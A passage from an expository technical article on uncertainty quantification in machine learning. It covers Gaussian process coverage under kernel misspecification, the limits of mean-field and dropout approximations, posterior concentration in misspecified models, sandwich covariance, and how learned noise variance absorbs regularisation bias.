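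The formula for $\hat s$ also limits how overconfident the fitted model can become. The fitted standard deviation is $\|m\|\sqrt{v(x)/n}$, and if the true function has a finite norm, the error can be as large as $\|f^*\|\sqrt{v(x)}$. The error is therefore at most $\sqrt n\,\|f^*\|/\|m\|$ fitted standard deviations. The norm of the posterior mean, $\|m\|$, does not shrink as observations accumulate, so this bound grows no faster than $\sqrt n$.

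Karvonen and colleagues extend this result to true functions that are rougher than the kernel's space allows, measuring smoothness roughly by the number of square-integrable derivatives. Suppose the kernel's space has smoothness $\alpha$, the true function has smoothness $\beta<\alpha$, and the $n$ observations are evenly spread over $d$ input dimensions. The fitted scale then grows at a rate of about $n^{(\alpha-\beta)/d-1/2}$, which widens the intervals and partly compensates for the larger errors. The ratio of error to standard deviation again grows no faster than $\sqrt n$, apart from logarithmic factors, however large the difference in smoothness. With the scale held fixed, the limit is $n^{(\alpha-\beta)/d}$. For $\alpha=4$, $\beta=2$, one dimension and 100 observations, these limits are 10 for the fitted scale and 10,000 for the fixed one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

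Both figures are upper bounds, and the theorems do not show that any function reaches them. Karvonen and colleagues tested the fitted scale on integrals of six functions, using up to 256 observations and a kernel space of smoothness 2. For functions of smoothness 1 and 1.5, the model appeared to become increasingly overconfident, but more slowly than $\sqrt n$. For functions of smoothness 2.5 and 3, the errors shrank at about the same rate as the intervals. Draws from this prior also have a smoothness of about 1.5, but they are equally rough everywhere, whereas the roughness of the test function with smoothness 1.5 is concentrated at three kinks.

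Wang (2020), in *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function*, reaches a more negative conclusion about the same procedure. When the true function lies in the kernel's own space, the fitted variance shrinks like $1/n$, but the worst-case bound requires it to stay near the squared norm. Wang proves that the worst-case ratio of error to interval width is then unbounded. This is compatible with the result of Karvonen and colleagues because they follow one fixed function as the data accumulate, while Wang allows a different worst function for each sample size.

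A fitted scale can also leave intervals much too wide. One example is estimating the integral of $x^2$ from 0 to 1, using $n$ evenly spaced values and the kernel $\min(x,x')$, whose posterior mean joins the observations with straight lines. The error is $1/(6n^2)$, while the posterior standard deviation with the fitted scale is about $1/(3n^{3/2})$. At 100 observations the standard deviation is 20 times the error, and at 10,000 it is 200 times. The function is much smoother than the jagged draws this kernel produces, and one adjustable scale cannot correct for that at every sample size.

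Averaging over the unknown scale instead of choosing its most likely value changes these conclusions little. With the usual uninformative prior on the scale, the Gaussian posterior becomes a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails when there are few observations. Karvonen and colleagues note that the two posteriors become indistinguishable in large samples.

### Noisy data and one frequency at a time

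With noisy data, it helps to write the true function as a sum of waves of increasing frequency. In the simplest model of this kind, the learner observes each wave's coefficient with noise of variance $\sigma^2/n$. A smooth prior gives high-frequency coefficients a small prior variance $\tau^2$. The estimate of a coefficient is the observed value multiplied by

$$\nu=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n},$$

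and its posterior variance is $\nu\sigma^2/n$. If the true coefficient is $c$, the estimate falls short of it by $(1-\nu)c$ on average. The next table uses a true coefficient of 0.5 to which the prior gives a variance of only 0.0001.

| Noise variance $\sigma^2/n$ | Weight $\nu$ | Average shortfall | Posterior standard deviation | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 50 |
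| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.007 | 35 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

Enough data will overcome the prior for this one coefficient. But a function has infinitely many coefficients, and the prior variance keeps falling with frequency. At any sample size, the prior therefore still dominates some of them, as in the first row. If the true coefficients shrink more slowly with frequency than the prior implies, the combined shortfall in their estimates can exceed the posterior standard deviation, however much data the learner collects.

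Botond Szabó, Aad van der Vaart and Harry van Zanten analysed this model in 2015. Its coverage depends on how smooth the prior is relative to the truth. Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati (2017), in *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression*, summarise the earlier finding that coverage can fall significantly below a fixed stated level or tend to 1 as data accumulate. Szabó and colleagues also estimated the smoothness of the prior from the data and enlarged the resulting credible sets (regions that contain a stated share of the posterior probability) by a factor. When observations are noiseless and the scale is fitted, widening the intervals by a factor of $\sqrt n$ would cancel the worst overconfidence allowed by the theorem for functions in the kernel's space. However, Karvonen and colleagues doubt that such widening has a statistical justification.

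Yang and colleagues found that in ordinary regression, when the prior is rougher than the true function, the shortfall becomes negligible and the coverage of 95% intervals settles at a fixed value above 95%. In one dimension with evenly distributed inputs, that value is 97.6% for a prior of smoothness 2 and 96.9% for a prior of smoothness 3.

The excess arises because posterior variance also includes the shortfall expected under the prior, as in the earlier example where coverage was 97% for a true value of 0. Across repeated experiments with the same function, the variance of a coefficient's estimate is only $\nu^2\sigma^2/n$. Summed over all frequencies, this repeated-sampling variance is three quarters of the posterior variance for a prior of smoothness 2. An interval of ±1.96 posterior standard deviations is therefore ±2.26 sampling standard deviations, which gives 97.6% coverage.

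This favours the rougher prior when the true smoothness is unknown. A rougher prior gives intervals somewhat wider than necessary, whereas one that is too smooth can give intervals that almost never contain the truth. Yang and colleagues assume that the noise variance is known and let the user choose the prior's scale. Wang shows that when maximum likelihood sets the variance instead, a user cannot have both reliable intervals and the best attainable rate of prediction for functions in the kernel's space.

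### Correcting the variance with held-out errors

*Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (Rivera, 2026) corrects a model's variance by testing it against held-out observations. The method repeatedly leaves out a fifth of the data, refits the model to the rest and predicts the missing outcomes. At each input, it subtracts an estimate of the noise variance from the average squared error, then divides the result by the average variance of the refitted models. A ratio of 4 means that the model's standard deviation should have been twice as large.

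The method limits each ratio to between 0.5 and 4 so that a few unusually large errors don't dominate. It then averages the ratios for inputs near the query, giving closer ones more weight, and multiplies the model's posterior variance by the result. If the held-out errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, it also uses a Student's t distribution to widen the interval.

Rivera fitted a squared-exponential kernel to data from Gaussian processes of varying roughness on a square. Three of the true kernels belonged to the Matérn family, whose parameter $\nu_M$ sets the roughness. Draws are twice differentiable at $\nu_M=5/2$ and continuous but nowhere differentiable at $\nu_M=1/2$. The figures below are for 100 observations on a regular grid and a query near the centre, over 1,000 simulations. The bootstrap column gives the better of two older methods, which allow for uncertainty about the kernel's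 parameters but assume its form is correct.

| True kernel | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, bootstrap | Coverage, corrected | Average interval length, uncorrected and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 94% | 96% | 99% | 0.98 and 1.67 |
| Matérn, $\nu_M=5/2$ | 88% | 89% | 96% | 1.27 and 1.88 |
| Matérn, $\nu_M=3/2$ | 82% | 85% | 94% | 1.48 and 2.14 |
| Matérn, $\nu_M=1/2$ | 63% | 69% | 86% | 2.11 and 3.65 |

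The squared-exponential prior can approximate any continuous function, including all of these true functions, so the failure comes from how the prior distributes its probability, not from limited capacity. Maximum likelihood fits a smooth kernel to a rough function by treating part of the roughness as noise in the outcomes. More observations did not solve the problem. For the roughest true function, uncorrected coverage at the same query was 62% with 36 observations, 69% with 49 and 63% with 100.

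The correction recovers most of the lost coverage when the mismatch is mild or moderate. In the roughest case, the true ratio of squared error to reported variance at this query was about 4.3, but each ratio is capped at 4, so the correction could not reach the right value. Coverage dropped to 81% when the observations were irregularly spaced instead of on a grid.

When the kernel was right, the corrected intervals were 70% longer than the uncorrected ones and contained the true value more often than they should. Rivera attributes this to the held-out tests, in which each model trains on only four fifths of the data and so predicts worse than the final model. The extra length is reasonable if the user doubts the kernel. But the correction needs observations near enough to the query to reveal the error, and it does not help where several kernels fit all the observations equally well but give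 different predictions at the query.

### What a prior on weights implies

The prior of a Bayesian neural network is usually a set of independent Gaussians on the weights. It looks neutral, but it implies a particular distribution over functions. Consider a network with one input, no output bias and $H$ hidden units,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{H}w_i\,\phi(u_ix+c_i),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function. Give each $u_i$ and $c_i$ a standard Gaussian prior and each $w_i$ a Gaussian prior of variance $1/H$. Since the units are independent and identically distributed, their sum approaches a Gaussian process as $H$ grows. Radford Neal established this connection in the 1990s. The kernel of the limiting process is

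$$k(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(ux+c)\,\phi(ux'+c)\big],$$

so the activation function and the variances of the weights do the work that the user of a Gaussian process does by choosing a kernel.

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation, keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. It gives the network a prior variance of $(1+x^2)/2$ at $x$, so the prior standard deviation is 0.71 at the origin and 7.1 at $x=10$. Shifting the inputs by 10, for example by recording temperature from a different zero point, changes which predictions are uncertain under the model. If the activation is instead the hyperbolic tangent, whose output stays between $-1$ and 1, the prior variance never exceeds 1. Observations cannot increase the variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, so in the wide limit this network's posterior variance is also at most 1 at every input.

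The scaling of the weights also affects the prior variance. If each $w_i$ had variance 1 instead of $1/H$, a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units would have a prior standard deviation of 22 at the origin. Widening the network without rescaling the prior would therefore increase the uncertainty, even though the user had learned nothing about the problem.

With noiseless observations at $-1$ and 1, exact inference in the wide ReLU network gives sensible posterior standard deviations of zero at those two inputs and 0.26 at the origin between them.

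### What simple approximations lose

Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The mean-field Gaussian family treats all weights as independent, so it needs little computation but leaves out the correlations that data create between them.

A linear model with two weights, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, shows the effect. Suppose that observations near the input $(1,1)$ have determined the sum of the weights fairly precisely. If each weight has posterior variance 1 and their correlation is $-0.9$, the variance of $f$ is 0.2 at $(1,1)$ and 3.8 at $(1,-1)$, where the data barely constrain the prediction. The standard variational objective heavily penalises an approximation that puts probability where the exact posterior has almost none. The best approximation with independent Gaussians therefore gives each weight a variance of $1-0.9^2=0.19$,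 so $f$ has a variance of 0.38 at both inputs. This is nearly twice the correct value at $(1,1)$ and a tenth of it at $(1,-1)$.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a related problem appears between two clusters of data. Andrew Foong, David Burt and colleagues proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) that two popular approximations cannot report much more variance between certain pairs of inputs than at the inputs themselves. One of the two is dropout. If each hidden unit stays on with probability $p$ at prediction time and the weights are fixed, the output variance is

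$$p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2\,\phi(u_ix+c_i)^2 .$$

The square of a ReLU applied to a linear function is convex, so between any two points its graph never rises above the straight line joining them. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the variance at any point on the line between two clusters can never exceed the larger of the variances at the two ends.

The mean-field Gaussian has a similar limitation when the line between the two inputs passes through the origin. The units are independent under this approximation, so the output variance is the sum of their variances. As $x$ moves away from the origin along this line, the variance of each unit's pre-activation increases in both directions, and its mean increases or stays constant in at least one of them. Each unit's variance at any point on the line closer to the origin than both inputs is therefore no greater than its variance at one of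 those inputs. Summing over the units, the output variance at such a point is at most the sum of the output variances at the two inputs.

For the observations at $-1$ and 1, if either approximation gives a standard deviation of zero at both observations, it must also give zero at the origin, where the exact value in the wide network is 0.26. Allowing a larger variance at the observations would avoid this, but the model would then appear uncertain about outcomes already in its data. The exact posterior avoids both problems because its weights are correlated, so different units' contributions cancel at the observations but need not cancel between them.

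These proofs apply to networks with one hidden layer. Foong and colleagues also proved that deeper networks can represent much more flexible patterns of variance with the same two families. However, variational inference did not reliably find those patterns, and in some of their experiments deeper networks still had too little variance between clusters. A family can therefore contain a good approximation that the fitting procedure fails to find.

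Later work found that the mean-field approximation, which can understate ignorance in some networks, can overstate it in others. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Beau Coker, Wessel Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) assumes Gaussian noise and an odd activation function (negating its input negates its output), such as the hyperbolic tangent. As the width grows, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior. The reported variance therefore stays high even at the training inputs, where exact inference would have reduced it.

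In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Pavel Izmailov, Sharad Vikram and colleagues compared several approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern network architectures. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a sampling method that needs much more computation but converges to the exact posterior if it runs long enough. The predictions of deep ensembles were closer to this reference than those of mean-field variational inference, although ensembles are not designed to sample from the posterior. They still differed noticeably from the reference, so one cannot assume that an ensemble's spread equals the posterior variance under the chosen prior.

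## Limited capacity and certainty about the wrong model

With enough data, a learner's error shrinks towards zero even under a fairly poor prior, provided its hypothesis class contains the true function. If the class excludes the true function, an approximation error remains no matter how much data the learner receives. This error is the distance from the true function to the best member of the class. Posterior variance doesn't include it, because the variance measures how far the data have narrowed the choice among members, and data can settle that choice completely even when every member is wrong.

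### Why the posterior settles on one member

Bayes' rule compares the members of a hypothesis class only with each other. Take two parameter values, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and $n$ independent observations. Each observation multiplies the posterior odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two members give it, so the log-odds are a sum that grows at a steady average rate:

$$\ln\frac{p(D\mid\theta_1)}{p(D\mid\theta_2)}\;\approx\;n\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\theta_2)-\mathrm{KL}(\theta_1)\big].$$

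Here $\mathrm{KL}(\theta)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution that produced the data to the one that $\theta$ describes. The odds depend only on the difference between the two members' divergences, so any misfit they share cancels. The odds in favor of $\theta^*$, the member with the smallest divergence, therefore grow exponentially against every other member. The maximum likelihood estimate also approaches $\theta^*$.

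Robert Berk proved in the 1960s that the posterior can concentrate at $\theta^*$ in this way. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out its shape for smooth models with finitely many parameters and a single closest member. In large samples the posterior is approximately Gaussian,

$$\theta\mid D\;\approx\;N\!\big(\hat\theta,\;V^{-1}/n\big),$$

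where $\hat\theta$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and $V$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence at $\theta^*$. The prior needs positive density around $\theta^*$, and the data must be able to tell $\theta^*$ from distant parameter values. The truth doesn't have to lie in the class, so the variance falls like $1/n$ whether it does or not.

*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) extends the result by replacing the usual smoothness assumptions with concavity of the log-likelihood and log-prior, which holds for linear regression with known noise and a Gaussian prior. Using a variational approximation to reduce computation doesn't avoid the problem, because *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (Wang and Blei, 2019) proves that variational posteriors centre on the same $\theta^*$.

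### A line fitted to a parabola

Let the true function be $x^2$, with inputs uniform on $[-1,1]$ and Gaussian noise of known standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$. The hypothesis class contains only straight lines $a+bx$. A line's divergence is then its average squared distance from the parabola divided by $2\sigma^2$, so the closest member is the least-squares line. The best slope is zero by symmetry, and the average of $x^2$ over the interval is 1/3, so the posterior settles on the constant 1/3. Each observation multiplies the odds in favour of the constant 1/3 over the constant 1/2 by about four (as a geometric average), although neither constant reproduces the parabola's curve.

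The posterior variance of the prediction at $x$ is approximately

$$v(x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(1+3x^2).$$

The 1 comes from the intercept and the $3x^2$ from the slope, whose uncertainty matters more the farther $x$ is from the centre.

| | $x=0$ | $x=0.58$ | $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Limiting prediction | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Error of the limiting prediction | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
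| Posterior standard deviation, $n=100$ | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Posterior standard deviation, $n=10{,}000$ | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 0.0020 |

At $x=1$ the error is 33 posterior standard deviations after 100 observations and 333 after 10,000, because more data shrink the posterior standard deviation without reducing the error.

The spread also fails to rank inputs by error, so a user can't rely on it to choose which ones to send to a person. It is smallest at $x=0$, where the prediction is off by 0.33, and 40% larger at $x=0.58$, where the line crosses the parabola and the error is zero. As in a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, $v(x)$ does not depend on the outcomes, so its ranking would match the ranking by error only by chance.

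The limit also depends on which inputs the learner saw. If the inputs had been uniform on $[0,1]$, the closest line would have been $x-1/6$, which predicts 0.83 at $x=1$. The posterior standard deviation there would again have been 0.002 after 10,000 observations. Two learners with the same hypothesis class and the same true function would become equally certain of predictions that differ by 250 standard deviations. With a hypothesis class that contained the parabola, both would have converged on 1.

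The data do contain evidence of the problem. Outcomes scatter around the constant 1/3 with a mean squared distance of 0.099, ten times the noise variance of 0.01 that the learner assumes. A person who plotted the residuals would see it at once, but the posterior variance again ignores them. (A learner that also estimated the noise level would count the misfit as noise.)

Vanishing posterior variance is nonetheless easy to mistake for vanishing ignorance. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) apply the variance split to wind power forecasts in *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*. They state that with unlimited data, a well-specified model's posterior converges to the true parameter "(or the best-fit parameter in the function class)", its epistemic variance vanishes, and the model has learned the distribution behind the data. The variance vanishes in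 both cases, but the model has learned the distribution only if the best-fitting parameter is the true one. They also check their epistemic estimate by testing how it responds to training set size. The straight line would pass such a test perfectly, since its variance falls a hundredfold between 100 and 10,000 observations.

### What the sandwich covariance repairs

A misspecified posterior can be wrong in two ways, and statisticians have a standard remedy for one of them. The remedy starts from how much the maximum-likelihood estimate would vary if someone collected the data afresh many times. In large samples that covariance is

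$$\frac{1}{n}\,V^{-1}D\,V^{-1},$$

where $D$ is the covariance, across observations, of the gradient of the log-likelihood at $\theta^*$. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance because $D$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. In a correct model $D$ equals $V$, and the expression reduces to $V^{-1}/n$, the posterior covariance. In a misspecified model the two generally differ.

Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example in which a learner estimates the mean of some observations, assuming their variance is 1 when it is actually $\sigma^2$. The posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt n$ whatever the value of $\sigma$, but the sample mean varies with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The nominal 95% interval covers the true mean 49% of the time if the actual variance is 9, and more than 99.9% of the time if it is 1/4. Misspecification can therefore make a posterior too narrow or too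 wide. In this example the posterior is centred correctly, so only its width needs correcting.

It solves very little for the parabola. The residuals around the best line contain misfit as well as noise, which makes $D$ larger than $V$. At $x=1$ with 100 observations, the sandwich standard deviation is 0.074, compared with 0.020 for the posterior. The posterior's 95% interval contains the best line's value, 1/3, in only about 40% of repeated experiments, while a sandwich interval contains it in about 95%. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), a review, notes that the sandwich covariance is a lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimators of $\theta^*$ when the true model is unknown. A narrower posterior therefore implies more precision than any such estimator can have. *Variational bagging* (2025) notes that credible sets from the usual posterior generally lack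 valid coverage under misspecification.

The sandwich variance measures uncertainty about the best line, not about the true function. The true value at $x=1$ is 1, which is nine sandwich standard deviations from the limiting prediction with 100 observations and 90 with 10,000. With 100 observations, the mean squared error at $x=1$ is 0.45. The sandwich variance contributes 0.0055 of this, or about 1%, and the rest is squared approximation error. The sandwich standard deviation also still ranks the inputs wrongly, since it is 0.031 at $x=0$ and 0.050 at $x=0.58$, although the error is larger at $x=0$.

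Whether that matters depends on what the user wants to know. An economist who asks for the average linear trend in a population wants the best line, and the sandwich covariance gives a valid interval for it. That interval doesn't help someone who has to act on the prediction at $x=1$, where the best line is wrong. Refitting the model on resampled data doesn't change this, because the variation among the refits approximates the sandwich covariance, so the refits also concentrate around the best member as the data grow.

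### A feature that the model cannot use

The same thing happens in classification, where it can be harder to notice because the predictions may be perfectly calibrated. Suppose the inputs fall into two equally common groups and also carry a binary feature B. In group 1, 99% of the labels are 1, and B marks the exceptions. In group 2, half the labels are 1, and B determines which. The group and B together determine every label, so there is no noise, but the model can only give each group a single probability. It might be an image classifier that shrinks its images before processing them and loses the small mark that shows B.

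Minimising divergence leads to the frequency of positive labels in each group. The posterior settles on 0.99 and 0.5.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting prediction | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.056 | 0.693 |
| Mutual-information term | 0 | 0 |
| Average divergence from the true probabilities | 0.056 | 0.693 |
| Largest divergence for a single input | 4.6 | 0.693 |

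After 10,000 examples from each group, the mutual information is about 0.00005 nats in both. The usual split therefore counts nearly all the predictive entropy as aleatoric, although the labels contain no randomness. The predictions are calibrated, since 99% of the inputs given a probability of 0.99 are positive, as are half of those given 0.5. They also satisfy Hoarau's stricter form of calibration.

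Predictive entropy is a better measure here than the spread. It equals the average divergence in each group, so it is correctly higher for group 2, the harder one. A user who referred high-entropy cases to a person would catch every doubtful input in group 2 but miss the exceptions in group 1. The model's predictions on those exceptions are its worst, because it gives a probability of 0.99 to a label that B rules out. Its output does not distinguish them from the other 99% of group 1.

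If B had never been part of the input, the true function would be 0.99 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2, the model would have learned it, and the remaining entropy would be aleatoric. The model's posterior, entropy and calibration are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the model, such as a second, independently drawn label for the same full input. Using a large network doesn't rule out this problem. It may approximate almost any function of the inputs it receives, but it can't recover a feature that an earlier processing step removed.

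### When the posterior misses the best member

So far the posterior has at least found the best member of its class, which is the usual expectation and has theorems behind it. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that the posterior also concentrates near the closest members in models with infinitely many parameters, under conditions on the size of the class and on the prior. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by example that such conditions matter, because concentration can fail even when the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the closest member.

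Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found the failure in ordinary regression. Their learner chooses among polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and assumes that the noise has the same variance at every input. A coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, the input is uniform on $[-1,1]$ and the outcome is noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The learner's only wrong assumption is that the noise variance is constant. The true regression function is zero everywhere, which the simplest model represents exactly, and the prior gives that model substantial weight.

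The posterior should strongly favor the simple model, but after 100 observations, about 50 of them at the point $(0,0)$, the Bayesian average is a wiggly curve that predicts badly. In the main experiments, the posterior moved to models of higher and higher dimension as the sample grew. The noiseless points at $(0,0)$ cause this failure, even though each lies exactly on the correct curve. The same learner did very well when trained only on the other points.

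Each polynomial in the class has a constant noise variance, but an average over many of them need not. Flexible polynomials pass close to the noisy training points, which lets them use a smaller noise variance than the best single member does. Their averaged prediction is narrow at $x=0$, where they all pass near zero, and wide elsewhere, where they disagree. The average thus imitates noise that varies with the input, which no single member can do. Half the data sit at $x=0$, where halving the variance of the prediction gains about 0.35 nats per point. Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect hypercompression because the averaged predictions encode the data in fewer bits than the best member would.

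A theorem of Andrew Barron's guarantees that, on average over time, the logarithmic loss of Bayesian predictions is at most slightly worse than that of the best member of the model. The guarantee holds here, and for samples below 100 the Bayesian predictions even beat the best member by a fair margin on logarithmic loss, though their squared error was far worse. Disagreement among the polynomials acts as a substitute for noise, so a user who read it as ignorance about the regression function would be misled about its source.

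These experiments are not a proof, because no experiment can include infinitely many observations and models. When Grünwald and van Ommen used ridge regression with a single high-dimensional model, the posterior did eventually find the best member, as expected from the theorem for finitely many parameters, but only with far more observations than a correct model would need. They also made an extreme choice by using points with no noise, but the effect persisted on a smaller scale when they moved these easy points, gave them a little noise and used a non-zero regression function.

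Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1 before applying Bayes' rule, which gives the data less influence relative to the prior. They choose $\eta$ by testing how well a single model, sampled from the posterior given the earlier observations, predicts the next one. A collection of polynomials does badly on this test if it predicts well only when averaged. In the polynomial example the method gives $\eta\approx0.4$, and the predictions recover.

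Raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1 can help find the best model in a class but can't produce a better one. In the parabola example, $\eta=0.1$ would widen the posterior by a factor of about 3.2 and bring its covariance close to the sandwich covariance. With 100 observations, the posterior standard deviation at $x=1$ would be 0.063, but the error would still be 0.67.

### Surrogate models and mechanistic models

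Scientists often replace a slow simulation with a surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to the simulation's output. That output has almost no noise, and researchers can usually generate far more data than the surrogate has parameters, so nearly all the remaining error is approximation error. Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, show that standard Bayesian regression does especially badly here. Its parameter uncertainty vanishes as data accumulate, while its expected logarithmic loss grows like one over the noise variance as the noise shrinks. For the line and the parabola, the closest member's divergence is 4.4 nats with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and 444 nats with 0.01, because the same misfit is less probable when the noise is smaller.

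In one experiment, a quadratic was fitted to a sine wave at 100 points. Even intervals of three posterior standard deviations, which should contain 99.7% of outcomes, significantly understated the errors on test points.

Swinburne and Perez then drop the idea that the parameters should converge. For each training point, they find the parameter values that reproduce that point exactly and otherwise fit as well as possible, and they require the distribution over parameters to cover all of these fits. For a linear model, each fit has a simple formula. With noiseless data from the parabola, the line that must pass through the point at $x=1$ is $0.5+0.5x$, and the one for $x=0$ is the constant 0. Across all training points, these lines range from about $-0.09$ to 1 at $x=1$ and from 0 to 0.5 at $x=0$, so they include the true value at both. The range does not shrink with more data. However, its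 width does not show where the errors are, since it is wider at $x=0.58$, where the best line is exactly right, than at $x=0$.

On a 1,596-parameter model of the forces between tungsten atoms, a more conservative version of the method left between 0.2% and 2% of test points outside its bounds, with the lower figure for the larger training sets. Its predicted average error was 23% higher than the measured one. These figures are for this method, not standard Bayesian regression, but they show that parameters can carry information about approximation error if one stops looking for the single best fit.

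Varner (2026), in *ParetoEnsembles.jl*, directly measures lost coverage in a mechanistic model of blood clotting with 34 chemical species. Varner generated synthetic measurements of thrombin, a clotting enzyme, and estimated ten of the model's rate constants from them, producing an ensemble of parameter sets that fit the measurements about equally well. The study did this first with a correct model, and then with a model in which six of the constants held fixed during fitting were off by 30%, so no choice of the ten could reproduce the data perfectly.

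| | Correct model | Six constants off by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted peak thrombin | 6–7% | 4–6% |
| Time points covered by 95% intervals | 87–90% | 31–48% |

The errors are from a single run of each version on new starting conditions, while the coverage for the correct model is averaged over five runs. The predicted peak was no worse with the wrong constants, because the ten estimated constants shifted to compensate, so checking only the peak's accuracy would not have revealed a problem. But the intervals did not include the remaining misfit, and their coverage fell to about half or less.

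The ensemble is not a posterior, as Varner stresses, so the theorem about posterior concentration doesn't apply to it directly. The ensemble was also somewhat overconfident even with the correct model, when its intervals covered the peak in only 40% of runs. Only the drop from its coverage under the correct model can be attributed to misspecification, and the size of that drop is uncertain because there was only one misspecified run. An imperfect model also doesn't always reduce coverage. When Varner fitted the same model to published laboratory measurements, which it can only approximate, the 95% intervals contained the measured time points at both concentrations left out of the fit.

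## Regularisation bias counted as noise

Replacing the straight line with a large neural network removes most of the approximation error, but systematic errors remain because training seldom reaches the best function the network can represent. Weight decay penalises large weights, early stopping ends training before the fit is complete, and a small sample may not reveal the function's shape. If the network also estimates how noisy the outcomes are, its noise estimate includes these errors.

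### Bias in a model that contains the truth

Take the parabola again, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but let the learner fit the curve $1/3+w(x^2-1/3)$, which is exactly right at $w=1$. Weight decay adds a penalty $\lambda w^2$ to the average squared error. Over the inputs, $x^2$ has a variance of 4/45, or about 0.089, so with plenty of data the learner minimises

$$0.089\,(1-w)^2+\lambda w^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=\frac{0.089}{0.089+\lambda}.$$

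With $\lambda=0.089$, the learner fits $w=0.5$ and predicts 0.67 at $x=1$, where the truth is 1. More data do not reduce this error unless $\lambda$ shrinks as the sample grows. Early stopping can produce the same error without a penalty. Gradient descent from $w=0$ with a step size of 0.1 reaches 0.5 after 39 steps, so a learner that stops there makes the same prediction.

The penalty also halves the spread of the fitted $w$. If someone redrew the outcomes at the same 100 inputs many times, the standard deviation of the fitted $w$ would be 0.034 without the penalty and 0.017 with it. The model therefore looks twice as certain, even though the penalty has moved its estimate halfway from the true value to zero.

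### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Jiménez and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into five sources.

| Source | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Approximation error | Distance from the true function to the best member of the hypothesis class |
| Estimation bias | Systematic distance from that best member to the average trained model |
| Data uncertainty | How much the trained model would change with a different training sample |
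| Procedural uncertainty | How much it would change with a different random start or order of the data |
| Distributional uncertainty | Difference between the training data and the data on which people use the model |

The average trained model need not belong to the hypothesis class. For example, an average of many decision stumps (trees with a single split) can have many steps and predict better than any single stump. The paper defines estimation bias as a difference in expected loss, so in that case the bias would be negative, which means it is not strictly a distance.

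Leaving distribution shift aside, the other four sources fit into a classical formula. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the prediction of one trained model and $\bar f(x)$ its average over training samples and random starts. Averaging the squared error over these and over new outcomes gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\big(f^*(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat f(x)\big]}_{\text{variance}} .$$

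The bias consists of approximation error and estimation bias. The variance consists of a procedural part, which is the average variance between random starts on the same data, and a data part, which is the variance between samples after averaging over the starts. Jiménez and colleagues extend the formula to other losses, including logarithmic loss, by replacing squared distances with the corresponding divergences.

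For the regularised parabola at $x=1$, with outcomes redrawn at the same 100 inputs, the noise is 0.01, the squared bias is 0.111 and the variance is 0.0001. Even a perfect estimate of the variance would therefore leave out almost all of the error that is not noise.

### Why learned noise absorbs the bias

Many regression networks have two outputs, a mean $\hat f(x)$ and a noise variance $s^2(x)$. Engineers train both by minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. For a fixed mean prediction, the expected loss at $x$ is, apart from a constant,

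$$\frac{\sigma^2(x)+\big(f^*(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2}{2s^2(x)}+\frac12\ln s^2(x),$$

because the squared distance from a new outcome to the prediction averages to the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. Setting the derivative with respect to $s^2(x)$ to zero gives

$$s^2(x)=\sigma^2(x)+\big(f^*(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2 .$$

*One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) derives this result. The position paper states it correctly in an appendix, but the version in its main text counts the noise twice when read with the paper's own notation.

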